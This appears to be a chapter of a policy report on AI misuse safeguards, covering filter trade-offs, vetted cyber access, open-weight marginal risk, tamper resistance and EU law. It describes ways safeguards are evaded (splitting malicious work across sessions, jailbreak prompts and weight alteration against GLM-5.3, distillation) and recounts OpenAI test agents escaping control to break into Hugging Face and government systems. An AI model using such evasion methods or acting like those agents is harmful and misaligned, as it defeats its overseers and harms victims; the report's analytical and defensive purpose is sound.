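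Anthropic made this trade deliberately when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. In August 2026 it retrained the classifier, which reduced biology-related fallbacks to Opus 5 by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. People asking about symptoms or lab results benefited most. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, so Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research.

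Anthropic also loosened its cybersecurity filters. According to its *Made with Fable 5.1*, Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session than with the previous safeguards. Part of the reduction came from a policy change that allowed Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities.

A classifier with a low average false alarm rate can still block most of the legitimate requests from a small group of users. If virologists send 1 in 1,000 of all legitimate requests, a classifier that blocked all of theirs and no others would have a false alarm rate of only 0.1%. Security researchers also have legitimate requests blocked, as Hugging Face's investigators found when closed models refused to analyse the attack on their company.

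Counting flags per account helps a provider separate misusers from most other users. At the rates above, an ordinary account that sends 1,000 requests would collect about one false flag, while an account with 20 harmful requests among its 1,000 would collect about 19 flags. But an honest virologist might also collect 19. To tell these two accounts apart, the provider needs to know who the users are and why they are asking.

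### Fewer filters for vetted users

Providers now relax some filters for customers whose identity and work they have checked. Anthropic reorganised its scheme for security professionals in October 2026. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company's generally available models block most cyber work because the same skills can be used to fix a vulnerability or exploit it. Anthropic gives approved users one of three levels of access, each with fewer blocks.

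The company tested these settings with Claude Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, a benchmark of multi-stage cyber operations, with five attempts at each of 10 challenges. The table's rules and results come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), and the figure for the highest level comes from ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026).

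| Access | Work it is meant for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **General** | Reviewing code, fixing known flaws, sorting security alerts | All 50 attempts blocked at the first prompt |
| **Defense** | Investigating incidents, analysing malware and vulnerabilities | 46 attempts blocked at some point, 4 successful |
| **Red Team** | Authorised break-in tests and simulated attacks | No blocks, 34 successful |
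| **Specialized** | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids | 67.6% success, measured without safeguards |

The filters respond to the level of access. Red Team users got almost the same performance as with no safeguards. The many blocks under Defense Access are probably intentional, because the benchmark tests attacks and this level is for defence. But the benchmark doesn't measure how often the filters interrupt ordinary malware analysis, which a defender would want to know. It also can't show whether the vetting keeps out impostors.

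Some evidence suggests that approved users do valuable work. Partners in Project Glasswing, an earlier Anthropic scheme for selected organisations, found at least 129,000 verified software vulnerabilities with Mythos models between April and July 2026. According to ETV Bharat, the vulnerability counts come from 33 reports that cover only some partners, who sorted their findings in different ways. The figures also don't show how many of these flaws the partners would have found with other tools.

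OpenAI's similar scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, still blocks requests for activities such as credential theft and attacks on other people's systems, even from approved defenders. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that the company was extending the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. For biology, OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers. The program offers selected institutions a less restricted service after considering safety indicators such as their biosafety controls.

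Vetting takes time and excludes some legitimate users. Anthropic aims to answer applications for Defense Access within a few days, but Red Team applications may take weeks, and individual researchers can't apply. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, only certain American organisations could use it.

Governments may influence who qualifies for access. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reported that OpenAI initially restricted GPT-5.6 Sol to customers approved by the Trump administration. OpenAI accepted this as a temporary step but said it shouldn't become the long-term default. A defender in a country on poor terms with the US government has reason to prefer a model they can use without approval.

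Approved accounts are also attractive to thieves, so OpenAI requires users with increased access to protect theirs against phishing. Anthropic found that criminals had stolen AI access keys during break-ins at companies and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

### Correcting or recalling a model

A provider can apply what it learns from an investigation to all its users at once. After finding people who used Claude to develop rockets and drone software, Anthropic introduced classifiers for weapons development and high-yield explosives.

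A central recall can cut off more users than it needs to. In June 2026, Anthropic shut everyone out of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because it couldn't tell which users were foreign nationals. On June 26, O'Brien reported, the government allowed Mythos 5 to return for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, several days before the public regained Fable 5. Anthropic could restore access selectively once it had a list of approved organisations. A provider can withdraw a model more precisely if it knows more about its customers, but they lose some privacy when it collects that information.

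Central control also spreads mistakes. An overly broad classifier at a provider blocks legitimate work for every customer, while a badly configured guard model at one hospital affects only that hospital.

### Monitoring against privacy

Monitoring requires records, but many business customers want the provider to promise to keep none, an arrangement called zero data retention. The platform that served the virologists used a service with this arrangement to hide the content of their requests. After Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, the virologists could still reach Claude through partners that offered zero data retention.

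Under Anthropic's proposed solution, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer stores its data in cloud infrastructure it controls, automated systems check for misuse, and by default the customer's own staff do any human review. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from autumn 2026 and, until it was ready, to let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 with zero data retention.

This arrangement should suit a bank worried about a dishonest employee. It looks weaker if the bank's managers are dishonest, since the people reviewing the alerts would work for those managers.

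A provider's monitoring can expose the data of people who never chose that provider. Anthropic says Moonshot AI secretly forwarded almost 300,000 requests from its customers to Claude over ten days, while those customers thought they were using Kimi. In the requests, Anthropic's investigators found camera footage tracking one person in Chengdu and working passwords from several large Chinese companies. The accusation comes only from Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot.

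### Spreading the work across accounts and providers

People can hide a harmful project by dividing it into harmless-looking parts. Claude refused nine of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user who was building spyware, but its safeguards worked less consistently when the user split the work into pieces across later, smaller sessions. Anthropic linked the pieces afterwards because they had all passed through its systems, but it cannot see work done elsewhere. For example, a Chinese military researcher used Claude together with a model on an internal network, where no provider could monitor it.

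Bans are often temporary. The operator of the virology platform regained access within days and was soon using new subscriptions under fresh identities.

Anthropic accuses Alibaba of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to distill Claude, which means training another model on Claude's answers. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to this campaign. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic moved to a second pool. A model trained this way can acquire some of Claude's skills without its safeguards. If the developer then publishes that model's weights, Anthropic can't control how people use those skills, even though it never published Claude's weights.

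Providers can share information with each other, as Anthropic did when it warned other AI laboratories about the virology platform. Such warnings make it harder for users to move from one company to another, but they don't help once the work moves to a local model.

Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at the think tank RAND, accepts that people will find ways around any single safeguard, including those of closed models. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), she recommends putting obstacles along the whole path to a biological attack, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. This screening works the same way whether the buyer got advice from a provider, a local model or a textbook.

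### When the provider's own agents cause the harm

Account checks and bans apply to customers, so they don't protect against agents that the provider itself is testing. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 also compromised IT systems controlled by the Australian and Canadian governments, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. OpenAI had kept the models' weights private, but this didn't keep the models under control.

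Because OpenAI ran the models centrally, it could still shut them down once it knew what they were doing. But outsiders had to rely on the company to notice the problem and act on it. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that he thinks many of the companies' safety concerns are genuine, but objects to leaving safety to the companies.

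## Misuse of published weights and the safeguards that remain

Misuse of a downloaded model is hard to notice because no provider monitors its use. Even when such misuse does harm, publishing the weights may not be the cause, because the same person might have done the same harm with an older model or ordinary hacking tools.

### What a release adds

A release's marginal risk is the difference between two amounts of expected harm:

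*marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it*

Suppose criminals try to break into small firms 1,000 times a year, and each success costs the victim $50,000. With ordinary hacking tools, 2% of attempts succeed, so the expected harm is $1 million a year. A developer is considering publishing a model that would raise the success rate to 6% and the expected harm to $3 million. The marginal risk depends on what the criminals could use instead.

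| Best alternative for the criminals | Success rate without the release | Expected harm without it | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hacking tools | 2% | $1 million | $2 million |
| An older open-weight model | 5% | $2.5 million | $0.5 million |
| A rival's equally capable open-weight model | 6% | $3 million | None |

Criminals can use a closed model in place of one with published weights only to the extent that they can get it to help them. A highly capable model with effective filters may therefore be less useful to them than a mediocre model without filters.

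Timing and defences also change the result. If a rival is going to publish an equally capable model in four months, the release in the first row adds four months of harm, or about $0.7 million. If the firms in the second row use the new model to repair their own systems and this cuts the success rate to 4%, the release prevents $0.5 million of harm a year.

Small additions can also accumulate. If four releases each raise the success rate by one percentage point, each adds $0.5 million, which its developer can call minor, but together they add $2 million. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend as well as the latest increase.

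Nobody knows the actual success rates. Researchers measure how well a model performs on test tasks and have to estimate from that how much it would help a criminal.

### Refusals can disappear on purpose or by accident

People who have a model's weights can remove the safeguards its developer trained into them. One capable team can publish an altered copy, so others can misuse the model without the skill to alter it themselves. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, count thousands of published text models modified specifically to disable safeguards.

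Ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals, even when the new training data is harmless. Özcan and colleagues warn that standard evaluations often miss this. If the lawyer fine-tunes gpt-oss-20b on her letters, it may refuse fewer harmful requests. That hardly matters while she is the only user, but a company that offers a fine-tuned model to the public should repeat its safety tests after each round of training.

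### OpenAI's worst-case test in 2025

Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger model for harmful work in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, by Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI, compares the altered model with both closed and open-weight models, so the test remains a useful example of how to estimate marginal risk.

The altered model did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below "High" capability in both fields. The altered model may have been slightly better at biology than other open-weight models of the time, but it didn't substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI concluded that publishing the weights would add little risk.

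OpenAI had an interest in this conclusion because it wanted to release the model. Still, the test was stricter than usual because it examined what the model could do after an attacker modified it, rather than what the published version would do. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release. OpenAI's conclusion applies only to gpt-oss and the alternatives available in 2025.

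### The lag in cyber capabilities

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that sells no models, estimates that open-weight models trail closed models in hacking skills by 4 to 7 months. The lag was 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. If this estimate holds, defenders have 4 to 7 months to prepare before open-weight models match the hacking skills of today's closed models.

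AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks. A technically trained novice could solve the 18 easiest, while the 8 hardest would normally require an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. The second consisted of simulated networks, including "The Last Ones", in which an attack takes 32 steps across about 20 computers. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Each model attempted it ten times.

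| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| **Short tasks** | Similar to Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Similar to Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier |
| **The Last Ones** | Similar to Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months earlier | Worse than Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |
| **Cost of one network run** | About $46 | $1.19 |

The range of 4 to 7 months fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro. On the network, DeepSeek's model did worse than a seven-month-old model that wasn't among the best even at release, so its lag there was longer than seven months. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stopped because it lacked hacking skills or because it lost track of a long plan.

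CAISI, the American government's testing centre, independently found that GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities are similar to those of Opus 4.6. This supports the lower end of AISI's estimate.

The open-weight models were also cheap. A network run with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 cost about $85, enough for 71 runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, and running the open-weight models on one's own hardware would cost a different amount.

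None of the simulated networks had active defenders or penalties for setting off alarms, so success there doesn't mean a model could break into a well-defended company. On the other hand, AISI didn't tune the open-weight models for the tests, which probably made them look slightly weaker than they are. The models' safeguards hardly interfered with the tests.

AISI also warned that it couldn't predict from its results whether open-weight models would soon match the large improvements that the closed models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. At first it seemed they wouldn't. AISI and CAISI next tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. K3 scored 32%, according to CAISI. That was higher than GLM-5.2's score, but The Decoder reported that the leading American models averaged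 76.2%.

### GLM-5.3 and the argument over it

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, and published its weights 11 days later. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company deliberately trained the model to find software vulnerabilities. In Z.AI's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a benchmark of known vulnerabilities, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

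Z.AI has an interest in good scores, and its methods affect some of the comparisons. noze's *GLM-5.3* notes that Z.AI adjusted the time limit to each model's speed on another cyber benchmark, ExploitGym. This removes the disadvantage of being slow, though speed might matter to a real attacker or defender.

Anthropic published its own tests of GLM-5.3 in September. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, conclude that the model can build complete exploits (working attacks on software flaws) without human help. They had seen this ability in Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected defenders. The scores below come from Kumari (2026), *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*.

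| Test | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Complete exploits on ExploitBench, 410 attempts** | 50 | 56 | Not given |
| **Full takeovers of a program's execution, 100 tasks** | 4 | 6 | 0 |

The differences between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview are small enough to be due to chance. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 also scored zero on the second test, which is Anthropic's own.

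In a session with human researchers, GLM-5.3 found several previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an attack that could read files on a visitor's computer. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, combined two known flaws, one of them in Chrome, into another attack. Kumari reports that this took 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of the model's work, and cost $20.40.

#### How weak were the safeguards?

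Fasano and colleagues report that they got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude with its safeguards on. In *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ*, a Japanese report on the tests, ITmedia cautions that these figures come from different conditions. A misleading prompt worked in 64% of cases and another prompting technique in 92%. The 100% figure applies only to a copy whose weights Anthropic had altered.

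Altering the weights cost about $4,400 in computing. The altered model refused between 2% and 12% of harmful requests on three standard safety tests. It did as well as the original in science and scored only a few percent lower on some of the cyber tests.

The comparison with Claude mostly reflects how the companies release their models. According to Tom's Hardware, the original GLM-5.3 refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's models did. But outsiders can't alter Claude's weights, and its provider can add filters that users can't remove.

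#### What the replies establish

Tom's Hardware questions how much the report matters. Anthropic sells closed models and was considering a stock market listing, so it benefits if people see open-weight models as dangerous. Altered copies of such models were already common, so it was no surprise that this one was easy to alter. Tom's Hardware also argues that running an altered GLM-5.3 at a useful speed takes enormous computing power.

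The commercial interest is a reason to seek evidence from other sources. One is CAISI, which had already assessed GLM-5.3 on September 17 and, as Fasano and colleagues note, found it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. CAISI doesn't sell models, but it is part of the US government, which is competing with China.

The argument about hardware is weaker for the Flash version. It has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, which would need 160 gigabytes at 4 bits each. Two of the small 128-gigabyte desktop computers that Buterin tested could run it, though perhaps slowly. A criminal group could also rent a server, so the size of these models is more of an obstacle to casual misusers than to organised ones.

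Kimi K3 is a better comparison for marginal risk than Mythos Preview, because anyone could download K3 a month before GLM-5.3, while most criminals had no access to Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 had four successes and K3 had none, which suggests that the release added some risk, but four successes in 100 tasks is little evidence. The estimate also has to include the benefits to defenders, which Fasano and colleagues acknowledge. For example, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 during the July attack.

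GLM-5.3's weights came out between four and five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. On these tests, that lag is near the lower end of AISI's range, even though K3 had seemed far behind only weeks earlier. A defender who plans around the average lag could be unprepared for a single strong release.

### Capability and observed harm

All these results measure what models can do under test conditions. The clearest evidence of actual harm involves image models. Casper and colleagues cite research showing that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Published weights have therefore already contributed to serious, large-scale harm, with models far less capable than those in the cyber tests.

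There is less evidence of misuse for language models. Researchers have found published versions fine-tuned for malicious tasks, but their existence doesn't show how many people they have harmed. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but that this didn't prove they were safe, because capabilities were advancing quickly.

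Comparing known incidents between open and closed models would be misleading. Misuse of closed models is more likely to enter the public record because providers have logs, whereas investigators of a break-in may never learn that a local model was used. Undetected harm from open-weight models could therefore be large or small, and the lack of records doesn't justify assuming it is large.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

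Since users can remove a model's refusals, some researchers try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. They remove texts on subjects such as biological weapons from the training data before training begins. A user who wanted the model to have that knowledge would then have to teach it to the model.

The best-known result comes from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and others. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on data filtered to remove material about biological threats. They then tried to teach the filtered models this material, using 300 million tokens of text and up to 10,000 training steps (adjustments of the weights, each made after the model processes a batch of examples). The filtered models resisted this substantially, and more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training. The researchers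 found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training, but it removed many harmless documents. This study and the later review by Casper and colleagues share some authors, so independent replication at larger scale would be valuable.

According to Casper and colleagues, OpenAI's researchers found one form of filtering ineffective for gpt-oss. Filtering seems to work best when developers remove an entire scientific field, and less well for narrow topics or general tendencies such as toxic language. Hacking is especially difficult to filter because models learn to attack software and to repair it from the same texts.

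#### When the user supplies the missing information

A model can use information in its prompt even if that information was filtered out of its training data. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could still answer questions about biological threats when the prompt contained a relevant textbook passage or scientific paper. An agent that can search the web may find such documents itself.

Supplying a model with documents on a subject filtered from its training data weakens the filtering but may not defeat it. Human experts are better than novices at finding and judging specialist information, and models trained on a subject could have the same advantage over models that were not. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models. Some methods of removing knowledge after training stopped a model from using supplied documents, but only until someone tampered with the model.

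### Training a model to resist tampering

A developer can also try to make safeguards hard to remove. One approach is to simulate attempts to alter the model during training, so that its safeguards will withstand real ones. Another, called unlearning, is meant to erase dangerous knowledge after training.

Developers of these methods often report that their models withstand training on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. In outside tests, however, the best methods last for only several hundred training steps, according to Casper and colleagues. In the worst cases, unlearning hides knowledge without erasing it. Tse and colleagues cite an experiment in which further training on as few as ten unrelated examples undid leading methods.

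Methods that withstand more training tend to make the model less knowledgeable or less fluent. Even a model that resists thousands of training steps may not be well protected, since those steps can take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Collecting suitable training data may be harder for an attacker, but researchers don't know how much of an obstacle this is.

In a newer approach, the developer trains certain dangerous capabilities into separate modules and leaves them out of the published version. The developer could still give defenders the full model. So far, researchers have demonstrated this only with small models.

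### Staged release

A developer can give a few people access before publishing the weights, so that testers can look for dangers and defenders can repair their systems. Z.AI, for example, gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners first and promised to publish the weights in about two weeks, after safety assessments. Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner of the consultancy Concordia AI, who believed that no Chinese laboratory had previously cited safety publicly as a reason for delaying the release of weights.

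No study has measured how much harm a staged release prevents. The closest evidence comes from Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in the project's first phase. That model was closed, so Anthropic could extend the restricted phase for as long as it liked.

Z.AI's restricted phase lasted 11 days. CAISI completed its GLM-5.2 assessment 22 days after that model's release, and many organisations take even longer to install a security update. A short delay may be enough to warn software makers about the worst flaws, but it can't protect everyone who uses their software.

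*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes Z.AI's guardrails as temporary, unlike the permanent registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their strongest hacking models. It also says the release gave both sides of the debate over open weights evidence to use. Supporters could point to the developer's precautions, and critics to how soon they ended.

#### Sharing only part of a model

Casper and colleagues discuss technical ways to extend the restricted phase. In a split deployment, users run most of the model's layers on their own machines while the developer keeps the rest on a server, so the developer can still refuse requests or end access.

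This arrangement is slow because each token requires a trip to the server and back. A machine that generates 60 tokens a second takes about 17 milliseconds per token, so adding a 20-millisecond round trip would cut its speed to about 27 a second. Attackers might also reconstruct the missing layers from the server's answers, and researchers don't know how much this would cost for a large model.

Developers could also lock a model to approved hardware or publish it in encrypted form. Practical methods for running encrypted models currently handle tens of millions of parameters, far fewer than GLM-5.2's 744 billion. Under all these arrangements, users lose at least some of the independence that makes running models locally attractive, so the arrangements are useful mainly as steps towards a full release.

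### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

The framework by Tse and colleagues sets out how developers should decide whether to publish the weights of a frontier model. Z.AI, which co-wrote it, publishes such models and earns money from them, so it has an interest in rules that allow this to continue. The framework asks developers to consider four dimensions of risk together:

- **Deployment environment:** where people will use the model and what oversight exists there. A developer can't control this after publishing the weights.
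- **Threat source:** who or what could cause harm, including attackers, careless users and faults in the model itself. For attackers, the framework distinguishes ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and groups with resources comparable to an AI developer's.
- **Enabling capability:** what the model makes possible, including after someone has modified it.
- **Societal resilience:** how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm, for example through better cybersecurity or checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

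A release crosses the threshold when the first three dimensions together create more risk than the fourth can offset. A model that is too dangerous to publish this year could therefore be acceptable in two years if defences improve.

#### Why open release gets a stricter threshold

Suppose a model without safeguards can complete a dangerous task in 30% of attempts, and its provider's filters stop 95% of them. As a closed service, the model would complete the task in 1.5% of attempts. If the developer publishes the weights and someone removes the safeguards, the rate returns to 30%. Under the framework, the assessment of a closed model therefore depends on what the service allows, while that of an open-weight model depends on the most a well-resourced group could get out of it, so a capability that is tolerable in a closed model may be too dangerous to publish.

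Publishing the weights also gives all four kinds of attacker access at once, and the developer can't exclude any of them. If the most skilled group shares its altered copy, ordinary users benefit from that work.

The argument depends on closed providers having effective controls, as the framework acknowledges. If a provider's filters stopped only 10% of the attempts in the example, its service would still help with 27%, and there would be little reason for separate thresholds.

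The framework then places each model in one of three zones:

| Zone | Risk | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| **Green** | Broadly acceptable, even for copies that someone has modified maliciously | Publish the weights, with documentation and monitoring of public feedback |
| **Yellow** | Tolerable only with further measures | Release in stages, limit access to approved users or offer a hosted service first |
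| **Red** | Unacceptable | Suspend the release |

The framework gives no formula for combining the four dimensions and relies on overall judgement, so two developers could put the same model in different zones and both claim to have followed it. The resilience dimension raises another problem because published weights are available everywhere. Even if well-defended banks can withstand attacks that use a model, criminals can use the same model against hospitals with outdated software. A cautious developer would have to consider the least prepared places the model could affect.

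The framework uses GLM-5.3 as its example of a staged release, but Anthropic's tests make it a difficult example. Under the framework, a developer must assess a model as an attacker could modify it. In the tests, the modified GLM-5.3 refused almost nothing and kept most of its skills. Its refusals would therefore count for very little, and only its limited marginal risk or its value to defenders could justify the decision to publish it.

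#### Why it leaves out loss of control

Loss of control means that AI systems act outside the control of the people responsible for them. The framework doesn't list this among the risks that open release increases, because Tse and colleagues see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse than keeping them closed. They would add it if such evidence appeared. The red lines that the framework adopts from an earlier document do cover loss of control, so its absence from the list doesn't permit publishing an uncontrollable model.

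The July attack on Hugging Face fits this reasoning, because the agents that escaped ran on closed models. But OpenAI could shut its agents down, which nobody could do for every copy of a published model. Publishing weights might therefore make an incident harder to end, even if it didn't make one more likely. The framework also warns that developers can't observe downloaded models, so evidence of such incidents would be slow to appear.

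#### Requirements that nobody yet knows how to meet

Many of the framework's recommendations depend on techniques that don't yet work reliably. Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems in five areas, and the table shows some of them alongside the framework's recommendations. The two documents aren't fully independent, because Casper commented on a draft of the framework.

| Area | What the framework recommends | What remains unsolved |
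|---|---|---|
| **Training data** | Filter out hazardous material | Predicting which texts produce which abilities, and filtering well in many languages |
| **Resistance to tampering** | Build in safeguards that survive further training | Lasting protection that doesn't damage useful abilities |
| **Worst-case tests** | Test the model after deliberate modification | Choosing which of many possible modifications to test, at an affordable cost |
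| **Staged release** | Widen access gradually | Keeping parts of a model secret without making it slow |
| **Tracing copies** | Mark the weights and identify modified versions | Marks that survive ordinary changes such as quantization |

Tracing is difficult partly because so many models exist. Mapping how the models on Hugging Face descend from one another would take millions of comparisons with current methods, and those methods can't handle models made by merging several others.

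Under the framework, worst-case tests are a necessary step before release. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation for ten of the most downloaded language-model families of 2025 and found such tests only for gpt-oss. Six of the ten mentioned filtering data for safety, some in only a sentence or two, and none mentioned training for resistance to tampering. Developers may do more than they report, but outsiders can't check undocumented work. The researchers also note that companies currently have limited incentives to develop robust safeguards for the models they publish.

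## Laws and points of control for published weights

A developer that ignores a voluntary framework, such as the one by Concordia AI and Z.AI, breaks no law. Governments can impose binding rules, but once copies of a model exist, those rules have to apply to the people who hold the copies or to something those people need, such as computing power. Özcan and colleagues compared the EU, the United States, China and the United Kingdom and found no commonly adopted standard for when or how developers should publish the weights of advanced models.

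### Can the law reach a model on a laptop?

Sokhansanj (2025), in *Local AI Governance*, argues that local use escapes both technical and legal oversight. Technical safeguards fail because the user controls the code. Laws fail because they are written for cases where an identifiable company runs the model, can see how people use it and answers to a regulator, whereas only the user oversees a model on a personal computer. To find out whether someone is using it to analyse private data or make deepfakes, the authorities would have to monitor private computers, which Sokhansanj considers impractical and a violation of individual rights. National borders do little to stop models from spreading, since someone can get a model past China's internet controls with a single download or disk.

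He also doubts that licences can fill the gap. Copyright may not protect weights, because no human wrote them. Developers usually enforce their terms by cutting off accounts on their own services, which has no effect on a downloaded copy.

The argument is strongest for models that fit on a home computer. Sokhansanj concedes that training a frontier model may still take a massive data centre and that the full version of DeepSeek-R1 needs several servers, although compressed versions run on expensive consumer machines. Kimi K3 needs at least eight data-centre GPUs. The most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity (Webster 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). The law can also regulate the people who sell, house and power that hardware.

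However, a company that runs a model on its own eight-GPU server doesn't normally have to tell anyone which model it is. The hardware barrier is also temporary. If home models trail the frontier by about a year, a capability that needs a data centre today may run on a gaming GPU in a year. Sokhansanj is therefore already right about small models, and will probably be right about today's frontier capabilities later.

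His own proposals are mostly voluntary. They include optional safety software that users configure themselves, standards set by open-source communities, and legal safe harbours that would protect responsible developers and users from liability, possibly on condition that they label AI-generated content. A therapist might welcome software that stops a model from giving patients harmful answers, but someone planning a fraud would not install it.

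### Seven points where a rule can act

| Point of control | Who has to obey | What a rule can stop | Once copies exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Training** | Companies with large computing clusters | Development of a dangerous model | The rule affects only later models |
| **Publication** | The developer | Release of an untested model | It is too late for that model |
| **Download sites** | Sites such as Hugging Face | Casual downloads | Other sites and private copies remain |
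| **Rented computing** | Cloud companies and model hosts | Use by people without their own hardware | The rule still works, especially for very large models |
| **Chips** | Manufacturers, exporters and resellers | New large clusters | Owners can keep using the chips they have |
| **Deployment** | Companies, hospitals and public agencies | Use in sensitive work | The rule still works where regulators can inspect |
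| **The harmful act** | Anyone the police can identify | Repeat offences, and some first offences through deterrence | The rule still works, but usually only after the harm |

A government can regulate training and publication by developers in its own country, but it has much less influence over developers elsewhere. The United States, for example, can't stop a company in Beijing from publishing model weights.

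Sokhansanj uses GPT-4chan, a model fine-tuned on posts from a notoriously hateful internet forum, to illustrate the limits of control over download sites. Hugging Face quickly took the model down, but people could still download it elsewhere. Larger models could spread the same way. A connection of 300 megabits a second can download all 1.56 terabytes of Kimi K3 in about 12 hours, so the main obstacle to using it is the hardware needed to run it.

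Laws against harmful acts apply whatever tool the offender uses. A November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China describes hacks of several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. It cites public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Hacking a bank was already a crime, so South Korea could prosecute the attacker without an AI law, but it first had to identify them.

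### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ calculations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Uploading the weights to a public download site counts as placing the model on the EU market, even if the developer is based outside the EU. The duties have applied to new models since August 2025. The Act gave the Commission power to enforce them, including with fines, from August 2026.

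The Act exempts open models from some of these duties unless they pose "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities or reach could cause large-scale harm across the EU.

| Duty | Closed model | Open model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Technical documentation for regulators** | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Information for companies that build on the model** | Yes | No | Yes |
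| **A representative in the EU, for foreign developers** | Yes | No | Yes |
| **A policy for complying with copyright law** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **A public summary of the training content** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Risk assessment and mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity** | No | No | Yes |

To qualify for the exemptions, a developer has to publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, modify and share the model freely. The Commission's guidelines exclude licences that require some commercial users to obtain separate permission. Kimi K3's licence requires this of large companies that sell access to models, so K3 probably doesn't qualify, although anyone can download it. The gpt-oss models' Apache 2.0 licence meets the licensing condition.

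#### When systemic risk restores the duties

The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate for language models is

*training calculations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens*

DeepSeek-V3, published in December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, a third of the threshold, even though it was one of the strongest open-weight models of its time. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model poses no systemic risk.

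The amount of computation used to train a model is easier to measure than the danger it poses, but it can be a misleading guide to that danger. Distillation lets a developer reach a given level of ability with much less computation, so two equally dangerous models can fall on opposite sides of a compute threshold.

The Act also lets the Commission ask a provider to withdraw or recall a model, but this wouldn't affect the copies of published weights that people already have.

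#### When a modifier becomes a provider

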